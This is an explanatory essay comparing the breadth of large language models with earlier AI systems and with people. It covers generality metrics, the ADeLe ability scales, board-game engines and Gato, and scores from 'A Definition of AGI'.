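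People had a clearer lead in object recognition. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reused data from an experiment in which people, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted picture of an object and then chose which of two undistorted pictures matched it. The viewers saw the distorted picture for a tenth of a second, and the researchers used the amount of distortion to measure difficulty. People were the most capable and the most general, and one neural network came second on both measures. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, but none of the networks did.

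Generality and capability were strongly correlated in this experiment (0.92). But the pictures covered only a small range of difficulty, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone might explain the correlation. The data also combined the answers of 1,472 anonymous people and five monkeys into group averages, so they are of little use for judging individuals.

Simple programs that learn from rewards by trial and error were more general than people in one test that compared them. Over 140 experiments, the two groups had similar capabilities, but the programs more consistently succeeded on easier tasks and failed on harder ones. The test's designers built its abstract environments from first principles, and everyday knowledge probably gives people little help there. The result fits Legg and Hutter's doubt that people would score much higher than learning algorithms on universal intelligence.

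The 13 sets of results gave little sign that more capable agents are less general. Capability and generality were positively correlated in ten sets and negatively in three, and most of the correlations were close to zero. Among 496 people who solved perceptual mazes, for example, the correlation was 0.03. About 13% of these people had negative generality, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes, possibly because they relied on a strategy that worked only for certain layouts. So an individual can be quite specialised within a task, even though people as a group tend to be general.

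None of these tests included an LLM. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention LLMs only in passing, describing the models of 2021 as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which is close to the weak generalist's profile. The experiments also tested only what the agents could already do. The researchers say the metric could be applied to learning, but that the difficulty of a learning task would depend on how much help the agent gets and which skills it already has.

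### How the difficulty scale affects the result

A low generality score can mean that the agent is specialised or that the difficulty scale is wrong. For example, in the study's odour span task, a rat has to tell a new smell from those it has already met, and researchers generally assume that the task gets harder as the number of smells grows. The ten rats handled up to 72 smells, and their success hardly depended on the number. Their average normalised generality was only 0.28, but this doesn't show that they were specialists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take the low score as a reason to doubt that the task measures a limited working memory.

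Even two reasonable scales of difficulty can give different results. The researchers examined 419 programs that classified the same 150 iris flowers by species. They first called a flower difficult if many of its ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. They then measured difficulty by the number of yes-or-no conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. The most general program was a type of decision tree on the first scale and, on the second, a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between groups. The correlation between generality and capability changed from −0.32 to 0.11.

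The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison between people and machines. Suppose someone rates the tasks in the invented ten-domain test by how hard they are for the jagged system. The 48% of tasks it can solve then fill the scale from 0 to 4.8, and the tasks it can't solve all lie above 4.8, so its generality rises from 0.88 to 1.

The person can do the same things as before. But if the tasks are evenly mixed within each part of the new scale, she solves two-thirds of those it rates easy and about 15% of those it rates hard. Her generality falls from 1 to 0.73, and she now looks like the one with the odd profile.

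For this reason, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from the task itself, such as the size of a maze. When no such measure exists, they use the results of other agents but warn that a population of agents is easy to distort. Adding many copies of an AI system that solves only a few hard problems would make those problems look easy and the other agents look strange. An LLM's generality therefore means something different when difficulty is based on human performance than when it is based on the performance of other LLMs. Only the human scale can show whether a model fails at things that people find easy.

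### Eighteen scales instead of one

A single difficulty scale is hard to build for a system that can attempt almost any question, because maze size can't be compared with the number of smells a rat has to remember. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), including Hernández-Orallo, instead rate each question on 18 scales. They call the resulting set of questions ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. Nature published the paper in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

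Eleven of the scales describe mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without demanding more of any particular ability. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

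The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. Roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which means almost everybody at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues based this rule on education statistics, since the knowledge levels correspond roughly to stages from elementary school to graduate study. They did not derive the levels by giving the questions to a sample of people.

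The link to human performance is therefore loose. One of their examples is a puzzle in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest this might be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule of thumb, only one person in a thousand should be able to solve it, but most children can by about age five.

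The ADeLe questions come from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. After faulty or unclear items were removed, 16,108 questions remained. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every question on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated 900 cases themselves and discussed their disagreements. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

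The ratings also show that a benchmark's name reveals little about its content. A civil service exam that supposedly tests logical reasoning also has substantial demands on most of the other scales. A bad score on it could have many causes, so it does not establish a gap in any one domain.

### What an ability profile contains

Zhou and colleagues draw a characteristic curve for each of 15 LLMs on each of the 18 scales. At each level of a scale, they use only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level, because a wrong answer to a question that requires a little history and a lot of mathematics doesn't show whether the model knows the history. They fit a smooth falling curve to the results and take the area under it as the model's ability on that scale. This is the same quantity as Ψ in the 2021 metric, and it usually coincides with the level at which the model gets half the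 questions right.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an average score of 62% on the 3,785 relevant questions. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the average would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each difficulty level and the ability estimate would stay the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on the other 14 models. By contrast, factor analysis, which looks for dimensions that explain the differences among many systems, can produce different results when someone adds new models.

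The models differed in their relative strengths as well as in their overall level of ability. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Some of these gains appeared even in reasoning models with only 7 billion weights, which had learned from the output of a larger model and knew much less than the biggest ones. Zhou and colleagues advise caution about the finding on other minds because it rests on only about 300 questions.

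An ability profile supplies some of the information that the 2021 metric leaves out. A model with a blind spot has a low value on one scale and high values on the others. A model that makes errors at every level of a scale has a flat curve on that scale, which means a large spread. The curves for attention were steep and similar across models, while those for knowledge of social science were flatter. But the profiles do not combine these two kinds of unevenness into a score for generality. A single score would require deciding how much each of the 18 scales should count, which brings back the problem of weighting tasks.

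### Predicting success on unseen questions

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each LLM, using only the 18 ratings and the guessing score as inputs. They compared it with a predictor that used averaged numerical representations of the words in the question, and with a small language model they trained on the full text of the questions.

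The scores below are averages over the 15 LLMs, weighted toward the stronger ones. Each score is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random question the LLM got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Where the new questions came from | 18 ratings and guessing score | Averaged words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
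| Unseen tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

Predictions based on the ratings were no better than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they were better on new ones. This is good evidence that the scales describe something different tasks have in common. If the scales only reflected quirks of the 20 benchmarks, they would have failed on a benchmark the predictor had never seen, as the averaged words did. The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate, off by an average of about 4 percentage points on unseen benchmarks.

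The results are less encouraging for the strongest models. On unseen benchmarks, the predictor's score fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is harder to interpret because GPT-4o was one of the 15 models and also rated the questions and helped to grade the answers. It was the most predictable of the models on familiar tasks, and its ratings may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular.

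Zhou and colleagues think that o1 and the other reasoning models were harder to predict partly because the battery has few questions hard enough for them. Even at level 5, the best models of late 2024 had success rates well above 0%. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but an ability estimate is only as good as the questions near that level, and models have improved a lot since then. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, with harder questions to match.

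The choice of benchmarks limits how well the profiles can measure breadth. Zhou and colleagues used only text questions with checkable answers, taken from benchmarks on which GPT-4-level models scored below 75%. This leaves out long pieces of writing, tasks with many acceptable answers and most of the easy things people do every day. It also leaves out most earlier AI systems, such as Go engines, which can't read the questions.

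## How much broader are large language models than earlier AI systems?

A good guide to an AI system's breadth is what it accepts as input and what people have to do before it can take on a different kind of task.

| System | What it accepted | What it took to move it to a new task |
|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver (1957) | A problem in logical formulas, with a starting point and a goal | Someone had to express the new problem in the same notation |
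| MYCIN (1970s) | A doctor's typed answers about one patient | Experts and programmers had to write new rules |
| Deep Blue (1997) | A chess position | Engineers had to write much of a new program |
| Watson (2011) | A quiz clue in text | Engineers had to supply new texts and tune the system again |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Positions in one board game | The rules of the new game, and training from scratch |
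| MuZero (2019) | Positions in one board game, or the screen of one video game | Training from scratch |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Text | An instruction or a few examples in the prompt |
| Gato (2022) | Text, images, game screens and readings from robot joints | Further training on examples of the new task |

### Systems that people had to rewrite

As McCarthy pointed out, most problems don't take the form that the General Problem Solver needed. Proofs in logic and geometry do, but to use the program on a dispute about a rental deposit, someone would first have to turn the lease, the law and the condition of the carpet into formulas, which is most of the work.

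MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. It started with a possible diagnosis, such as infection by a certain bacterium, then looked for rules that would establish it and asked the doctor for the facts those rules required. It then recommended an antibiotic and adjusted the dose to the patient's weight. Collecting the rules for a new subject was slow. The developers of CADUCEUS, a later system, wanted to cover all of internal medicine instead of MYCIN's blood infections, and they built its knowledge base from years of interviews with one leading diagnostician. CADUCEUS could eventually diagnose up to 1,000 diseases but couldn't do anything else.

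Chess programs of Deep Blue's generation were even harder to adapt to other tasks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that such a program scores a position by adding up features that people chose, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It searches possible continuations and skips any that a better alternative has already ruled out. Nearly all of this is specific to chess, so a Go programmer could not reuse the formula for pawn structure, for example.

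IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, came closest to an LLM in one respect, because it could take a question on almost any subject in ordinary language. But it could only give short quiz answers, so it could not have drafted a letter or fixed a program. IBM nevertheless promoted it as a system for all sorts of problems. In *AGI Progress Report*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes that promotion alongside DeepMind's hopes for AlphaGo, and says both successes led some people to overestimate the systems' abilities. His warning is a good reason to count the tasks LLMs can do rather than rely on how impressive they seem.

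### One training method and sixty specialists

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, uses a general training method, which makes it easy to mistake for a general system. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and pick a move. The program is given only the rules, starts with random play, and learns by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the search's choices and the final result.

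Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, with almost identical settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two, although DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. In matches of 100 games each, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and it won 60 against an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero.

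However, they trained a separate copy for each of the three games the method covered. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

MuZero made the method more general because it can plan ahead in a game without being given the rules. It uses three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into an internal summary, the second predicts how that summary will change after a given move, and the third estimates which moves are good and what the outcome will be. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. They did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

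DeepMind again trained a new network for each game, so applying MuZero to 60 games produced 60 specialists. Each one also needed a lot of practice. Even a version of MuZero designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames a second. Earlier video-game agents also needed separate training and long practice for each game. R2D2, the previous record holder, used 37.5 billion frames to learn directly from experience which button presses led to higher scores, without planning ahead.

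### Gato

The best rival to LLMs as a single broad system was Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022. It came two years after GPT-3, so it was another route to breadth, not an earlier stage. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and one network with one set of weights performed all of them. Gato could caption photographs, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted words, pictures, button presses and joint movements into one long sequence of numbers, and the network learned to predict what came next, much like a language model.

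DeepMind reported that Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. This was a big advance on MuZero, which needed a separate network for each game. But Gato was less broad than its task count suggests, because most of the tasks were video games or simulated robots, and many were similar to each other. Gato could name Paris as the capital of France, but when someone asked it for a poem, it replied that it didn't know exactly what to write. GPT-3 could write poems, though it had no robot training.

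Gato therefore handled more kinds of inputs and outputs than GPT-3, while GPT-3 could deal with a wider range of subjects. They also differed in how people added tasks. To add a new game or robot movement, Gato's developers had to collect demonstrations and adjust the model's weights.

### How language models became broad

LLMs became broad in several stages, and only some of them involved any deliberate attempt to add tasks.

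The breadth of large language models began with their single kind of output, the next piece of text, because a great many tasks can take that form. Completing "The French for cheese is" requires a translation, "17 + 25 =" a sum, and "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. Stars out of five:" a judgement of someone's opinion. Earlier systems, such as spam filters and translation programs, had different outputs for different tasks. An image classifier for cats and dogs has one output for each animal, so its developers have to alter the network if they want to add horses.

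Training on text then gave the models practice at all these tasks. A model can predict the next word of a recipe better if it has learned how long rice takes to cook, and the next line of a program better if it keeps track of which variable holds the total. Developers don't have to list these skills in advance, and they often find out which ones a model has only after training it.

A language model's skill at chess doesn't always match its general ability. People post chess games online in written notation, so a model that learns to predict text also gets some practice at predicting moves. This is probably why GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that does no separate reasoning before it answers, is rated 1643 in ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. GPT-5, which is far more capable on most tasks, is rated 1085.

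GPT-3 then made a third feature widely known. This was in-context learning, or picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. If a user types "bread: bakery", "medicine: pharmacy" and "stamps:" on three lines, a good model will continue with "post office", even though the user never said that the task was to name where each item is sold. The two finished lines are part of the text the model is continuing, and they make a place far more probable as the next words than, say, the price of a stamp.

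In-context learning made it much easier to move a system to a new task. MuZero needed weeks' worth of play and a team of engineers, while GPT-3 needed only a few lines of text, which someone who knew nothing about neural networks could write. However, the adaptation lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. It also may not involve learning anything new, because the model may just be recognising a pattern that was common in its training text. Easy adaptation therefore doesn't show how well LLMs cope with unfamiliar tasks.

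GPT-3 was still awkward to use. If a user typed "Explain clause 7 of this lease", it might continue with "Explain clause 8 of this lease", because exam papers list questions that way. Developers addressed this with instruction training, in which they trained models on requests followed by good answers. They then had people compare pairs of answers and adjusted the models toward the preferred ones. This probably added little knowledge, but it let people use the knowledge a model already had just by asking.

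The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums and coding exercises, and training makes successful attempts more likely. AlphaZero also learned from results, but it started with random moves and practised a single game. An LLM starts this stage with broad knowledge, and developers can train the same set of weights on many kinds of problem.

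Developers also extended the models beyond text. Chalmers uses the name "LLM+" for language models with additions such as images, sound, database queries, the ability to run code, or a physical or virtual body. The system converts pictures into the same kind of numbers that the model uses for words. To use a tool, the model writes a command, which the harness recognises and carries out. The model can therefore operate a lot of software that was never designed for it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page about its 2026 flagship model, says that the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but none of the earlier systems except perhaps Gato could even have received such requests.

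### Counting the tasks

A list of office tasks would exaggerate the gap between LLMs and earlier systems, because office work is mostly text. The narrow column of Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grid makes a tougher test. Its examples are mainly specialised systems, so a list of what those systems do gives each of them a task it is good at. Leaving out the essays and simple code, which are in the column because of LLMs, the examples in the full column come to 13 tasks:

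- doing arithmetic;
- translating a program into machine code;
- following typed instructions about toy blocks;
- carrying out spoken requests, such as setting a timer;
- answering quiz questions;
- answering questions about a picture;
- spotting abusive comments;
- correcting written English;
- making a picture from a description;
- playing chess;
- playing shogi;
- playing Go;
- predicting the structure of a protein.

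Here, a system can attempt a task if it accepts the request in an ordinary form and returns the right kind of result without being retrained or reprogrammed. It does the task well if it at least matches an average adult who has the skill, which is the grid's standard for "Competent".

| System | Can attempt | Does well |
|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver, MYCIN | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaGo | 1 each (8%) | 1 each (8%) |
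| One trained AlphaZero or MuZero network | 1 at most (8%) | 1 at most (8%) |
| AlphaZero's method, after three separate trainings | 3 (23%) | 3 (23%) |
| Gato | about 6 (46%) | 1 at most (8%) |
| An LLM assistant of 2026 with images, sound and tools | 13 (100%) | about 9 (69%) |

These are rough estimates. Gato gets credit for attempting the arithmetic, the corrections, the abusive comments and both kinds of question because it could produce text, and for the blocks because it could stack them. The nine tasks credited to the LLM are all except shogi, machine code, Go and proteins. Shogi and machine code are doubtful. Go and proteins count as attempts only because the assistant will return a move or coordinates, which may well be poor. Changing two or three entries would still leave a wide gap between the last row and the others.

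The gap in breadth between LLMs and earlier systems is smaller if we count only tasks done well, and smaller still if doing well means matching the specialised system instead of an average adult. Current LLMs outperform the older systems at the typed instructions, the spoken requests, the quiz, the English and the questions about pictures. They still perform worse than compilers, board-game engines and AlphaFold at those systems' own tasks, and they are less reliable at long sums than a pocket calculator unless they can use one. An LLM is the only system that can attempt all 13 tasks, but it is the best available system for perhaps five to seven of them.

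A different list of tasks would change the size of the gap. An LLM can attempt all 63 text tasks behind the ADeLe questions, while Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero can attempt none. Gato's own 604 tasks would favor Gato, because an LLM would need extra software to turn its words into joystick or motor commands and would often be too slow for games that run in real time. These comparisons support the claim that LLMs are much broader than any earlier trained system across the subjects people read, write and talk about, but they don't justify a figure such as ten or a hundred times as broad, because that ratio depends almost entirely on the list.

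### Where specialised systems still win

Chess is the best measure of how far a general model falls short of a specialised one, because players of all kinds have ratings. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 11 games.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster. These ratings are on the scale that the website Lichess uses for blitz, a fast form of chess. A Google DeepMind chess network that picks moves without search reached 2895 on the same scale, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). If these ratings are accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about two points in 100 games against that network. Engines that search are stronger still. Stockfish is rated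 3652 on a list for computer programs, which uses a different scale.

The ratings for LLMs are less certain than they look. ChessBenchLLM, which uses Lichess's scale for slower games, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a similar rating of 2178 in its high reasoning setting, but GPT-5.6 Sol only 1587. Differences in time limits, prompts and reasoning settings could explain the gap of almost 500 points between GPT-5.6 Sol's two ratings. If they do, the model doesn't have one fixed level of skill. The ratings are also based on few games. The table's top LLM in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a rating of 2243 after 13 games, with a margin of about 200 points either way.

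LLMs are nevertheless improving at chess. ChessBenchLLM rates GPT-4, from 2023, at 6, while a program that moves at random is rated 400. About one in eight of GPT-4's first attempts at a move was illegal. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is rated 1334, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is rated 1996. Astra's rating is higher than that of Maia-1900 (1816), a program that imitates fairly strong human players, so it seems fair to count chess among the tasks that LLMs do well by human standards.

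The gap is larger in Go, at least for the models of 2025. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) compares general LLMs with versions of the Go engine KataGo that imitate human players of different ranks. The beginner version scored 67.4% on the paper's test. General LLMs scored well below that, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 34%. Newer models may be better, but they are still measured against Go engines. *TsuGO* (2026), which tests LLMs on 600 problems about whether a group of stones will survive, includes KataGo as one of its comparisons.

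Predicting how a protein folds is different because most of the relevant knowledge is not in prose. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures that laboratories had measured. A chemist who asks an LLM agent for a structure will probably get the best result if the agent runs AlphaFold or a similar program. Being able to run such a program makes the agent more useful, but the accuracy of the prediction comes from the program.

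Specialised systems still outperform large language models on tasks that depend on exact calculation, on searching a very large number of possibilities, or on data that people rarely put into words.

### Is it only the text interface?

One could object that the comparison is unfair because LLMs can read requests and most earlier systems couldn't. Deep Blue failed to explain the lease because it wasn't built to read requests. On this view, the comparison shows that LLMs have a better interface but tells us little about the abilities behind it.

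Without its text interface, an LLM could receive none of the 13 tasks, and jobs that don't fit into text, such as catching a ball, are still largely beyond an LLM on its own. But being able to accept any input doesn't make a system able to do every task. ELIZA, a simple dialogue program from the 1960s, accepted any sentence people typed but mostly turned their words back into questions, though Chalmers notes that some users treated it as if it were conscious. Similarly, the 57 Atari games all use a screen as input and the same 18 joystick actions, yet each of MuZero's networks could play only the game it had trained on.

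A more direct test is to give a specialised system a text interface and see whether it becomes broad. Bhaskar and colleagues did something close to this with QUEEN, which connects Leela, a very strong chess network, to a small general-purpose language model. They first trained the connection with questions about where the pieces were and what they could do. They then taught the system to write explanations, using examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, and improved it over seven rounds of analysing the positions after its own best moves. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's, and its explanations were almost as coherent as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

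Unlike Leela, QUEEN can discuss chess in words. But the chess network doesn't help it with leases or recipes, and any ability it has there comes from the language model's training on varied text. The interface is therefore necessary to explain LLMs' breadth, and the training data explains most of the rest.

### Is it a collection of separate skills?

Andrew Ng accepts that LLMs are more general than earlier AI but disagrees with how people picture that generality. In *Large language models are general but not that general*, he says that LLMs first became broad through training on the public web, and that progress took much more work once developers had used nearly all of it. To make a model handle a niche in healthcare, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase that text. To make the model use a web browser, they may have to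 build many simulated environments in which it can practise a narrow set of tasks. An LLM's breadth might then come more from many separately trained skills than from a general ability to learn.

The Go results fit Ng's description well. General LLMs were poor at Go although the web has plenty of text about it. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* also describes LoGos, language models trained specifically on Go. LoGos reached 88.6% on the same test, slightly above the version of KataGo that imitates the highest amateur rank. The skill came from Go training rather than from general ability.

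But the same result shows how LLMs differ from a collection of specialist systems. LoGos scored higher on general tests than the ordinary Qwen2.5 models its developers compared it with, so it learned Go without losing its general abilities. By contrast, DeepMind had to train a new network for AlphaZero to play shogi. There is also some evidence that training in one area helps in others. For example, Zhou and colleagues found tentative gains in reasoning models' ability to understand other minds. Ng himself says that models generalise to a limited degree, and he expects this to contribute to further progress.

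Ng's objection doesn't matter to someone who wants a lease explained and then a program fixed. Whether the model learned these skills together or one at a time, it can now do both, and no earlier system could do either. The objection is serious for someone who wants to know how the model will do at a job that nobody prepared it for, because having many trained skills is only weak evidence that it will manage a new one. Some of his examples may be out of date. He writes that models trained on the whole public web still struggled to use simple websites reliably, but OpenAI now presents computer use as one of Astra's main strengths.

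### Can a system be new, superhuman and general at once?

A different objection, from an online discussion of AI, is that any performance by a current system has at most two of three qualities: being interesting (new and useful), superhuman, or general (reflecting understanding that applies across domains). AlphaFold's predictions are interesting and superhuman but not general. An LLM that instantly writes a poem in which every word begins with "m" is superhuman and, in a weak sense, general, but the result is not interesting. Training methods such as AlphaZero's are general in that they apply to many kinds of data, and they produce interesting results, but they are not superhuman because people learn better across many different settings.

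The objection is a useful reminder that the broadest systems are often not the most brilliant, as the 13 tasks also suggest. But "general" in the objection describes the understanding behind a single performance, while the claim about LLMs is about how many kinds of task one system can perform. A model could lack at least one of the three qualities in everything it did and still do thousands of different things, while MuZero would still be limited to one game per network.

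The rule is also fragile as a claim about what AI can achieve, because it has no exceptions and rests on examples. A single result would refute it if that result was new, went beyond what human experts had managed, and drew on ideas from several fields. Research mathematics is a likely place to look for one, because the work can draw on distant fields and other people can check the proof. Even then, people might disagree about whether a proof reflected real understanding or an unusually effective search, and the rule includes no test for telling the two apart.

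## How do language models compare with people on tests of human mental abilities?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, using a list of abilities from psychology. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores models against that standard from 0% to 100%. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 57%. Scores vary widely between abilities, and GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but none for retaining new information.

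### A map of human abilities

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human mental abilities into a hierarchy. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many different tests and using factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together. For instance, people who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to be good at repeating a list of unrelated words, which suggests that both tasks depend on the same ability. Most major IQ tests now follow CHC theory.

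*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the hierarchy as having three levels, with a single general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination.

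Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and use ten domains worth 10 points each. They chose equal weights because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, performance on tests of on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on other mental tests well, but this may not be true of AI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
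| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, understanding other minds, planning, adapting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
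| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, creating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from the domains for sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had no abilities, and 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Scores didn't change in three domains, two of which concern long-term memory.

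People call this pattern a jagged profile, meaning that a model is strong in some domains and weak in others that people find no harder. GPT-5 can do competition-level algebra, which is difficult for most adults, but it can't do something they find easy, such as remembering tomorrow what someone told them today.

### How the tests award points

Hendrycks and colleagues give the full 2 points for science to a model that gets the top grade in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology. The exams are Advanced Placement tests, which American students take at the end of high school, and the top grade often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or higher. A model that knew all three sciences as well as a professor would score no higher. The culture questions are less academic. In one, the tester plays the first 18 seconds of "White Christmas" and asks for the next word.

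The tests of on-the-spot reasoning include Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. The researchers use two private sets and present the puzzles both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. For each form, a model gets no points if it scores below the human median, 1 point from the 50th to the 90th percentile, and 2 points above that. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points.

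It scored zero on adaptation, which is measured with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The solver sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. A model must make fewer than 15 errors to earn the single point available.

Because points depend on thresholds like these, a model can score zero for an ability it partly has. GPT-4 got 0 for reasoning because it reached none of the required standards, even if it sometimes drew correct conclusions. Both models got 0 of 4 points for avoiding invented facts, which requires an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions without internet access. In visual perception, a model that masters one of the five tasks gets 2 points, the same as a model that masters four, and only mastering all five earns 4 points.

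On the characteristic curves discussed earlier, this procedure checks roughly one level of difficulty in each domain. It measures breadth at the level of a well-educated adult, and extra skill in a domain can't raise its score above 10 points. This is sensible for a measure of generality, but the totals are coarse. The paper specifies tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so different graders may arrive at different scores.

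A score of 100% is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. A graduate would lose 5 points if she had forgotten all her calculus, had never reached competition level in algebra or geometry, and couldn't tell which of two notes is higher. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that full marks would represent a highly proficient person, not just anyone with a degree. Their table gives scores for two models but none for people, so it doesn't show how far real adults fall short of 100% or how uneven their scores are across abilities.

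### Why long-term memory storage scores zero

In the memory tests, a tester gives the model a phone number, a limerick, a 3,000-word story or several faces with names. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester asks for the number or the limerick, the main points of the story, or the name that goes with a face. Other tests check whether the model still follows a user's preferences, such as how to sign off an email, a week later.

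The second part must take place in a new session, with external tools switched off. An LLM can hold a great deal of text in its prompt, but this text is gone when the session ends, and ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights. GPT-5 therefore starts the new session with no record of the phone number. In the same session, the model could look the number up in its prompt, and the test would measure working memory instead.

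Developers can work around the problem by keeping a very long record of past work in the prompt, or by having the harness search a database and add relevant notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long prompts are expensive and fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated context, and that retrieving documents is not the same as learning from experience. One real solution they suggest is an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

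Their objection is stronger for some tests than for others. A harness that saved short notes could handle the phone number and the email preferences, and a user wouldn't care where the information was stored. The harness would have more trouble recognising a voice from two days ago or judging which parts of a long project will matter later.

Burnell and colleagues also include memory in their Google DeepMind framework, but they assess how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it does so. They also recommend testing a system with its built-in tools, so an assistant that saves notes could get credit. Under the rules of *A Definition of AGI*, the same assistant might get none if the tester counts its notes as an external tool.

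Either choice leaves the result hard to compare with people. The comparison is unfair if the assistant has a notebook and the human volunteers don't, but if everyone has one, the test mostly measures note-taking. GPT-5's score of zero is good evidence that its weights don't store new experiences, but it doesn't show what an AI product built around GPT-5 could remember.

### Combining ten scores into one

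The total is an arithmetic mean, so it depends on how the domains are weighted. GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, and fall to 50% if the three memory domains did.

Speed and hearing are the most doubtful domains to include. A deaf adult's intelligence is no less general than anyone else's, and Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Although GPT-5 reads and writes quickly, it gets only 3 points for speed, mainly because many of the other speed tests involve images, sounds or moving a mouse. But leaving out both domains would change the totals only to 30% for GPT-4 and 60% for GPT-5.

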